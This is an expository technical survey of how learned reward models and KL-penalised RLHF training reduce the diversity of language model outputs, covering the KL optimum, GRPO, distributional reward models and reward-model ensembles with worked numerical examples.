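# Reward model designs that leave room for diverse high-quality outputs

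## How does a learned reward narrow what a language model says?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and it answers a prompt by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of writing. They then adjust it to give answers people like better, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

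This later training makes models more useful but also tends to make them repetitive. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The name was Astrid in more than a tenth of 10,000 attempts. Nothing in the prompt favours Astrid, and hundreds of other names would have worked as well.

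The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is the same model before reinforcement learning. A mode is a distinct kind of good answer, which may be worded in many ways. For example, if a prompt asks for a crime story, one mode is a heist story told by the getaway driver.

### From comparisons to scores

The second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. People do not supply such numbers directly. They read two responses and pick one, so developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and under which the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

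$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two responses have the same score, each wins half of comparisons. A gap of 0.2 between their scores means the higher-scored response wins about 55% of the time, and a gap of 1 means 73%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets out the standard recipe, in which training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the recorded pairs. The model therefore learns scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

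Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter here. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that it doesn't change the best policy for that prompt either.

The gap between two responses' scores reflects how consistently raters choose one over the other, not how much better it is. If nearly everyone slightly prefers the story with the tidier ending, the gap will be large even though nobody cares much. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) makes this point in economists' terms, saying that Bradley-Terry scores are not automatically utilities. Policy training nevertheless uses them as utilities.

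### The penalised objective and its optimum

If developers trained the policy only to earn the highest expected score, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response. Korbak and Perez (2022) call this outcome a degenerate distribution in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Even when several responses share the top score, a policy that always gives the same one is still optimal, as Lanchantin and colleagues observe.

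Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. With $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $R$ for the reward, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log ratio of policy probability to reference probability. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

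This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take logarithms of the solution, which gives $R(y) = \beta \log \pi^{*}(y) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta \log Z$. Put that expression for $R$ into the objective, and the reference terms cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

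The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^{*}$. So training under a KL penalty amounts to matching the target distribution $\pi^{*}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) uses the same target but trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Dividing the target probability of one response by that of another removes $Z$, and what remains is the odds formula:

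$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times e^{(R(y_1) - R(y_2))/\beta}$$

The odds of one response against another after training equal their odds before training multiplied by the exponential of their score gap divided by β. If every wording of a mode earns the same score, the formula also holds for whole modes.

If the reference model finds two responses equally likely, their scores differ by 0.2, and β is 0.05, then the exponent is 4 and the optimal policy gives the better-scored response about 55 times as often as the other. Raters preferred that response in 55 of 100 comparisons, but the policy gives it about 98 times out of every 100 that it gives one of the two. The table shows how quickly these odds grow. Each cell under a value of β shows the odds in favour of the better-scored response under the optimal policy, starting from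 equal reference probabilities.

| Score gap | Comparisons won | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.5 | 7.4 | 55 | 490 million |
| 1 | 73% | 7.4 | 22,000 | 490 million | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

At β = 1, the policy would reproduce the raters' split. Any smaller β exaggerates that split, because the policy's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

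If two responses have equal scores but the reference model produces one nine times as often as the other, the exponential is 1 for any β and the odds stay at 9 to 1. At β = 0.05, the rarer response would need a score higher by 0.05 × log 9, or about 0.11, to become equally likely.

### Why the optimum itself can lack variety

These two calculations are central to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026). GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target distribution is frequently narrow to begin with, so even a perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would arrive at a narrow policy. People often blame the lost variety on poor exploration or clumsy optimisation instead.

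Training turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. When the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.001, reportedly a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better-scored response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally likely before training. This is a problem for creative work because reward models are least reliable when comparing good answers. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* describes a case where a response only marginally better than an already very good one becomes ten times as likely, and expresses doubt that the learned model can reliably tell the two apart. A policy trained this way concentrates on whichever good answer the reward model's errors favour.

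A rare answer stays rare relative to a common one when both receive the same reward. If the reference model writes nine stories about a lighthouse keeper for every one about a bus driver, and the reward model scores both equally, the optimal policy keeps the nine-to-one ratio. Lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference model but doesn't change this ratio.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. Both derivations are correct, and the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. For someone asking a model for ten story ideas, an answer with probability 10⁻⁴³ may as well have probability zero, so the ratios between the probabilities of responses are a better guide to collapse.

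Reversing the two arguments of the KL term does not help preserve diversity either, though some researchers have tried it because they believed it would spread probability more widely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reversal leads to a different family of optimal distributions, but equally scored responses still keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model.

Raising β flattens the exponential and brings back more of the reference model's variety, but also more of the bad answers that training was meant to remove. Developers don't always choose β with variety in mind. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply human-feedback training to language models fixed a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to adjust β at each step to keep the policy at that target. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying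 all scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

Some training schemes periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which changes the target distribution. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, each exact update multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$. The factors compound over successive updates, with graded scores as well. After three rounds at β = 0.05, the gap of 0.2 in the example yields odds of about 160,000 to 1 instead of 55 to 1.

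### Group-based training

No laboratory computes the optimum directly, because nobody can list every possible response. Training works from samples. A widely used procedure is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model. At each step the policy writes a group of several responses to one prompt, and the reward model or an automatic checker scores them. Each response then receives an advantage, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes as

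$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, with limits on the size of each step and usually a KL penalty. PPO, an older method, needs another network to estimate the policy's expected reward on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so developers tend to run it with many more samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

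Dividing by the standard deviation affects variety because near-ties among good answers push the policy as hard as real differences in quality do. If four stories score 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, their advantages are roughly 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Four stories that score 8, 6, 4 and 2 receive exactly the same advantages. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on rewards built from yes-or-no judgements, notes that even when the policy gives only good responses to a prompt, most of them can receive a negative update while the few best receive a positive one. If all the scores in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal for GRPO.

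### Training can narrow the policy further than the optimum requires

Sampling a finite group of answers causes a further loss of diversity. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in which every correct answer earns the same reward, and tests its proposed remedies on mathematics problems. At the ideal optimum for that setting, no correct mode loses probability. With a finite group, however, a mode that isn't sampled gets no direct push. Once the policy does well on a prompt, the correct modes in the group gain probability, partly from the correct modes missing from it. A mode with a 10% share is missing from 43% of groups of eight, and each absence makes the next slightly more likely. Fan and colleagues add that the loss can spread to related prompts, because all prompts share one set of parameters.

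With a learned reward that gives graded scores, a response gains probability at the optimum only if its score exceeds $\beta \log Z$. As β shrinks, this threshold rises towards the highest score available, so a good but second-best story can lose probability even with infinite samples. The reassurance about the ideal case therefore does not extend to this kind of reward.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes a related mechanism in idealised training on reward alone. The gap between two answers' log-probabilities changes at a rate equal to the first answer's probability times its advantage, minus the same product for the second. (Advantage here means reward minus the policy's average reward, with no division.) If both answers have an advantage of 0.5 and their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the products are 0.15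 and 0.05, so the more common answer's lead grows although neither answer is better. The drift weakens as poor answers disappear, because both advantages then shrink towards zero. A KL penalty also pulls the policy back towards the optimum derived above, but only weakly when β is small.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer. They present this as support for their account of the optimum, but the odds formula predicts only that the two digits keep their reference odds. Most runs settled on 1, which already had the higher probability under the reference model. A large enough initial difference could explain those runs, but it cannot explain the ones that settled on 2, so something in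 the training process took those past the optimum.

Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in the invented-person task. They used DPO to train Llama to prefer well-formed answers over malformed ones. No name, city or job was preferred over another, but variety still fell. It fell more when the model trained on its own fresh output at each step than when it trained on a fixed set of pairs. Both experiments use very simple tasks, and neither measures how large the extra narrowing is for long stories or advice.

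### How researchers measure variety and quality

Five measures recur in this literature.

- Distinct semantic classes: the number of different things that a set of responses says, once a judge has grouped together those that say the same thing (the NoveltyBench benchmark uses a trained classifier as the judge).
- Distinct n-grams: the share of word sequences of a given length in a set of responses that are not repeats.
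- Embedding distance: how far apart responses lie when a separate model turns each into a vector that represents its meaning.
- pass@k: the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct.
- Win rate: the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's response to another's.

As Lanchantin and colleagues point out, neither pass@k nor win rate detects repetition. A model that always returns the same excellent response can do well on both.

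Measures of variety can also disagree. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on chat prompts with GRPO and a learned reward, then tested it on creative questions. Its n-gram score rose from 0.41 to 0.50, suggesting more variety, but its embedding diversity fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The average number of distinct classes went from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error. New phrasing for much the same ideas would produce this pattern. A claim about recovered variety is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it is based on.

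### Where a design can intervene

A reward model can be designed to output more than a single score per response. A single score doesn't show whether raters agreed, how uncertain the prediction is, or whether a different reader would have chosen differently. A model that keeps some of this information can avoid scoring two responses very differently when there is little evidence that one is better.

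Scores can also be combined across samples. The formulas above score each response independently of the policy's other responses, so the tenth response about a lighthouse keeper scores as high as the first. Adding a bonus for responses that differ from the rest of their group, or giving the whole group one score, makes the reward depend on the other responses.

Another option is to transform the scores before training. If the transformation shrinks a gap of 0.2 between two good stories to 0.01, the odds at β = 0.05 fall from 55:1 to about 1.2:1. However, flattening the top of the scale does not change the reference odds, so the pair with 9:1 odds would keep them.

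Finally, developers can choose the target distribution first and work back to a reward or training rule that produces it. They might make each answer's probability proportional to its reward, or give equal probability to every answer above some standard. GX-Chen and colleagues aim for equal probabilities with a correction called MARA, which raises the reward of a good but rare answer just enough to make it as likely as a common one. For the nine-to-one pair at β = 0.05, the increase is the 0.11 worked out earlier.

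## Can a reward model record that people disagree?

When 60 of 100 raters prefer one story and 40 prefer another, an ordinary reward model can represent the split only as a small gap between two scores, which policy training then magnifies. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) treat this as a failure of representation and prove that a policy trained under the usual KL penalty gives the majority's choice a share of its output far larger than the majority's share of the population.

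### How training amplifies a majority

For two answers, their result is the odds formula rewritten in terms of votes. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, a reward model that fits the comparisons exactly gives a score gap of $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. With equal reference probabilities, the policy's odds are then

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

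If people split 60/40 between two answers, the odds for the majority's answer are 1.5. At β = 0.1, the policy raises those odds to the tenth power, which gives about 58, so it produces the majority's answer about 98% of the time. With an 80/20 split, the policy's odds are about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and values below 0.1 favor the majority even more.

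The result extends to many answers if people's choices fit the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry to more than two options. Then $p$ is the share of people whose favourite is a given answer. The paper opens with an imagined survey on how best to reduce income inequality, where four options get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy would choose the 55% option about 99.996% of the time.

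Data preparation can make this worse. Developers usually replace a split vote with a single majority label, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. If five raters each have a 60% chance of preferring the first story, the majority label favours it 68% of the time, and the policy's odds at β = 0.1 rise from 58 to about 2,100. They can avoid this step by training on the share of votes each response received, known as a soft label.

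Slocum and colleagues don't claim that every disagreement should be preserved. Raters disagree on about 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and much of that may be random error. When it is, favouring the majority cancels out mistakes. But the gap between two scores doesn't show what produced it. A gap of zero may mean that every reader finds two stories equally good, or that half love the first and hate the second while the other half feel the opposite.

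### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they received or a lapse of attention. The paper proves that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the alternatives.

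Borda count can work against divisive answers. One of their proofs uses three options that can be read as stories valued by readers. An experimental story is valued at 10 by 60% of readers and at 0 by the rest. A conventional story is valued at 3 by 90% of readers and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values a dull story at 2. The experimental story has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 and 2) and wins 60% of comparisons against either rival. But the conventional story beats the dull one 90% of the time, which raises its Borda count to 0.60, just above the experimental story's 0.57. The reward model therefore scores the conventional story highest, and training then concentrates the policy's outputs on it.

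### Giving each response a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model outputs a distribution of values for each response. They built two versions by replacing the last layer of a language model.

The mean-and-variance version has two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which together define a normal distribution. For each pair in which a rater preferred response 1, training minimises

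$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a random draw for response 1 exceeds a random draw for response 2. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that response 1 wins 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2 it predicts 64%. Split votes can therefore widen the distributions instead of pulling the means together.

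The categorical version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Its loss is likewise the negative log probability that a value drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the other, with ties counting half. Unlike a normal distribution, this one can peak at both ends, as it should for a story that readers either love or hate.

To test whether these models detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The prompts often revealed which instruction applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then measured $r^2$, the share of total variation in value that comes from differences between responses rather than spread within each response's distribution. For the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$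 was 0.89 on helpfulness data and 0.77 on harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The corresponding figures for the categorical model were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values on the combined data show that both models detected the conflict without labels for which instruction applied. However, the researchers created this conflict by mixing two instructions, and differences in literary taste may be much less pronounced.

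The levels of $r^2$ also depend on the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues stabilised the categorical version by adding a small training bonus for spread-out probabilities. The bonus may explain part of this version's lower scores, since some of the spread in its output would then come from the bonus rather than the raters.

### Learning quantiles from ratings

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, starts from numerical ratings instead of comparisons. His training data covers 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and for each one his model predicts 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Each quantile has its own small linear layer on top of a frozen Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters. For quantile level $\tau$, prediction $q$ and actual rating $l$, the loss is

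$$\begin{cases} \tau\,(l - q) & \text{if } l \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - l) & \text{if } l < q \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The model therefore learns to predict a value that about 90% of ratings for similar responses fall below.

A second network, the gate, weights each attribute based on the prompt. The model uses these weights to average the 19 attributes' 5th percentiles into a final 5th percentile, and does the same for each of the other percentiles it predicts. Dorka trains the gate on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the mean of the final distribution as the score.

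Dorka describes the final output as a mixture that can have several peaks, but the model produces it by averaging quantiles, which can erase peaks that a true mixture would keep. Suppose a response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, both with certainty, and the gate weights the two equally. Mixing the distributions would give one peak at 0 and another at 1. Averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 at every level, as if everyone were indifferent to the response. Averaging therefore loses conflicts between attributes, although it can preserve disagreement within a single attribute.

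On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, Dorka's model scored 91.2%. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8%, and the Bradley-Terry model that supplied the frozen backbone scored 83.6%. ArmoRM therefore achieves most of the improvement over Bradley-Terry without predicting a distribution. Dorka didn't train on conflicting annotations of the same response and leaves those to future work.

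### Distributions without a fixed shape

Newer designs assume less about the shape of the score distribution. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from image generation. The network starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a score remains. Running it many times on the same response gives many scores, and their distribution can have any number of peaks.

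Wang and colleagues compared these scores with repeated human annotations and found that the model's output was more clearly multi-peaked where people disagreed more. This is more direct evidence that a reward model can record human disagreement than a drop in $r^2$ is.

Wang and colleagues' method for comparison data needs more caution. Comparisons contain no scores, so the method assigns a target of +0.5 to the preferred response and −0.5 to the other. If a response wins half its comparisons, its predicted reward distribution would tend to have a peak at each target. That could happen because readers strongly disagree, or because they don't care and pick at random.

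### Disagreement or ignorance?

A reward model's distribution may be wide because people want different things, or because the model was trained on too little data to predict what they want. Statisticians call the spread from disagreement aleatoric uncertainty and the spread from too little data epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces only the epistemic kind. If readers disagree about which of two stories is better, both are worth offering, but if the model has too little data, one of them may be bad.

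Researchers use the word "uncertainty" for both disagreement among people and ignorance about the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their distributions to represent hidden context, and say that these need not narrow to a point even with infinite data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for uncertainty-aware reward models, makes the more common assumption that each response has one true reward and that people's disagreement is noise in the comparisons. Under that assumption, any uncertainty about the reward itself is due to ignorance.

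A dataset with one label per pair makes it hard to tell disagreement among readers from the model's own uncertainty. Suppose each of 100 pairs of stories has a tidy ending in one version and an open ending in the other, and 60 of the 100 labels favour the tidy ending. Those labels could mean that 60% of readers like tidy endings, or that readers agree about every pair, the tidy ending suits 60 of the stories, and the model hasn't yet learned which ones. Five raters per pair would distinguish these cases, because about nine in ten pairs would have divided votes if tastes differ, whereas every vote would be unanimous if readers agree.

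*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports that a model's uncertainty rose both when some training labels were reversed to imitate inconsistent raters and, in a separate test, when the model was given unfamiliar kinds of data. A high value alone therefore doesn't show whether the raters were inconsistent or the data was unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives variance among annotators its own term, but for agents trained with Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning, and not for language models.

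Comparisons record which response people prefer but not how strongly, so adding raters doesn't remove every ambiguity. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two options, the first of which is worth 0 to everyone. If the second is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, its average value is 1. If it is worth 1 and −3 instead, its average is −1. Votes split evenly in both cases, so no number of comparisons can show which option is better on average.

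Fang and colleagues prove a related result for mean-and-variance models. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same factor leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so comparisons cannot establish the absolute size of a spread. They solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, such as whether a story is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. The thresholds for these labels can be set at 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a story above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Votes between these two stories would split evenly, but the labels show that opinion on the second is more divided.

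In their experiments, however, Fang and colleagues derive the threshold labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. These labels, which set the size of the spread, therefore don't come from a sample of readers, although the soft labels in the comparison data still reflect split votes.

Even real splits vary in how much they matter for diversity. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined split votes by hand and found that people disagreed over length, formatting, personal taste and when a model should refuse. When the disagreement is over length, a long and a short version of the same story may satisfy both groups without adding a second idea. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations reflect no underlying preference. If so, part of a split comes from people who answered only because they were asked.

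### What averaging does to the policy

Standard policy training needs one number per response, and the obvious choice is the mean of the distribution. Wang and colleagues use it for reinforcement learning, and Dorka uses it for one of his two policies. But the odds formula then contains only the means, so the spread has no effect on the optimal policy.

Suppose 60% of readers score a heist story 1 and a ghost story 0, and the other 40% score them the other way round. A perfect distributional model would record two peaks for each story. Averaging gives the heist story 0.6 and the ghost story 0.4, so the optimal policy favours the heist story as much as it would if every reader had given those scores. Drawing a random score from the distribution at each training step doesn't change this optimum, because the objective depends only on the expected reward.

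Averaging could strengthen the majority's preference. A Bradley-Terry model represents a 60/40 split as a score gap of 0.41. A mean-and-variance model also accounts for spread in the scores, so it can need a larger gap between the means to predict the same vote. If both standard deviations are 2, that gap is 0.72. Training on those means alone at β = 0.1 would give odds of about 1,300 to 1 in favor of the majority's answer, compared with 58 to 1 under Bradley-Terry. Developers could offset this by raising β, though this usually produces more bad answers. These figures are calculated from the formulas, and real models may show a smaller effect or none.

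*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of effective scores that reduce a distribution to one number, including pessimistic scores and, as a limiting case, the mean. These scores depend on the spread, but each response still gets the same score for every reader. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that diversity-aware training can still fail to be plural if it reduces acceptable alternatives to a single target.

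The main results for distributional reward models, listed in the table, concern accuracy, safety and overall policy performance. None of them measures how varied a policy's outputs are.

| Design | Output for each response | Training data | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Mean and variance, or ten probabilities | Comparisons | Detection of hidden context, preference for harmful responses, helpfulness accuracy |
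| Quantile reward model (Dorka) | 19 quantiles | Ratings, plus comparisons for the gate | RewardBench accuracy, the policy's mean and low-quantile rewards |
| Anchored mean and variance (Fang and colleagues) | Mean and variance | Soft labels and threshold labels | Reward-model and policy performance |
| Diffusion reward model (Wang and colleagues) | A sample of scores | Ratings or comparisons | Benchmark accuracy, agreement with repeated human annotations, policy performance |

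Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their reward models on 187 pairs of responses, one harmful and one safe, without training a policy. An ordinary model scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs, and the categorical model did so in 32.1%. The categorical model's rate fell to 13.4% only when they scored each response pessimistically, by the bottom 1% of its distribution. In this test, recording the spread helped only when the scoring rule used it.

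Slocum and colleagues measured output variety using 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Their models produced more varied responses, but the gain came from a separate entropy term in the training objective, not from a reward model that records disagreement.

Recording disagreement also can't help when raters agree. Raters who don't care whether an invented person is called Astrid or Maria would give both names the same narrow distribution, which would not correct any bias toward Astrid in the reference model.

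Even for divisive responses, these distributions don't show whether two responses please different readers, which matters for variety, because each distribution describes one response in isolation. Suppose a heist story, a chase story and a ghost story each delight half of readers and bore the rest, so all three have the same distribution. If the heist and chase stories delight the same half and the ghost story delights the other, then offering the heist and ghost stories pleases everyone, while the heist and chase stories please only half. To favour the better pair, the reward would have to depend on who is reading or on what else the policy has offered.

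## Does penalising or rewarding uncertainty change the variety of outputs?

Training a policy on average scores treats confident and uncertain scores alike. Pessimism lowers a response's reward when the reward model is uncertain about it, and optimism raises it. Researchers mostly use pessimism to stop a policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and optimism to collect more informative training data. The uncertainty they consider usually reflects what the reward model hasn't learned, rather than disagreement among raters. Variety is rarely the goal, but both approaches could affect it strongly because reward models tend to be most uncertain about unusual answers.

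### Combining several reward models

The common way to estimate this ignorance is a reward ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. The seeds changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Where the data leave a score open, the five models can arrive at different values. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ into one reward:

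$$\text{mean: } \bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i R_i \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2$$

If one of five models overrates a bad story by 5 points, the mean rises by 1 and the policy can exploit the mistake, so the mean is not a cautious rule. The minimum guards against this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the story, but one model that scores too low can then reduce the reward for a good response. The variance penalty lowers the reward when the models disagree, at a rate set by λ.

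The minimum and the variance only make sense if the models share a zero point, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't give them one. If one model scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, the minimum will usually be that model's score, and the variance will be large even if all five models rank the responses identically. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* warns that developers often overlook this problem.

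Five full reward models take a lot of compute, so later designs share one language model and train several small output layers on top of it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) does this and uses the lowest of the layers' scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the output layers have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, yet they still give the same responses different scores after identical training.

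### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues treat the reward $r$ of a response as a random quantity with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and ask which single number should replace it in the KL-penalised objective. They derive an optimistic answer and a pessimistic one:

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right] \qquad\qquad \tilde r_{\text{pess}} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

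The optimistic version follows from the optimal policy, which weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. When $r$ is uncertain, one can average that weight over the possible values of $r$ and convert the result back into an effective reward. The exponential gives high values extra weight in the average, so the effective reward is never below the mean of $r$.

For the pessimistic version, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who replaces the believed distribution of rewards $p$ with a worse one, $Q$. The adversary minimises $\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)$, where the second term penalises moving $Q$ away from $p$. The best $Q$ for the adversary is $p$ with the probability of each reward multiplied by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Substituting this $Q$ back gives the formula above, an effective reward that is never higher than the mean.

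If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the two formulas reduce to

$$\tilde r = \mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The rules of Coste and colleagues are special cases of the pessimistic formula. For a normal distribution, the formula gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the mean and the variance penalty are the first two terms of a series, and later terms depend on features such as skew. When β is very large, the penalty on changes keeps the adversary from making any, which leaves the mean. As β approaches zero, that penalty disappears and the formula gives the minimum.

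Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, though they say the two need not match. This choice greatly affects how pessimistic training is. At a KL coefficient of 0.01, sharing β sets λ to 50, whereas Coste and colleagues report results with λ at 0.1 and 0.5.

### What the formula implies for variety

In a constructed example, four reward models all score a conventional story at 0.70. Two of them score an unusual story at 0.45 and the other two score it at 1.05, so its mean score is 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The reference model assigns both stories equal probability, and β is 0.1.

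| Rule | Effective reward of the unusual story | Odds, unusual to conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism, normal formula | 1.20 | about 150 to 1 |
| Optimism, exact formula | 0.98 | about 17 to 1 |
| Mean | 0.75 | about 1.6 to 1 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.705 | about 1.05 to 1 |
| Pessimism, exact formula | 0.52 | about 1 to 6 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | about 1 to 12 |
| Pessimism, normal formula | 0.30 | about 1 to 55 |

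Averaging gives a fairly balanced policy here, while the normal formula almost eliminates one story or the other. The normal formula's pessimistic value of 0.30 is lower than any of the four scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this fault, which appears at small β, but still recommend the formula for small ensembles because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five models, the estimate's typical relative error is about 71%, and an error of that size in the example's penalty of 0.45 would change the odds by a factor of about 24.

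The example suggests the hypothesis that if reward models disagree most about answers unlike their training data, strongly penalising disagreement should remove those answers and leave the conventional ones.

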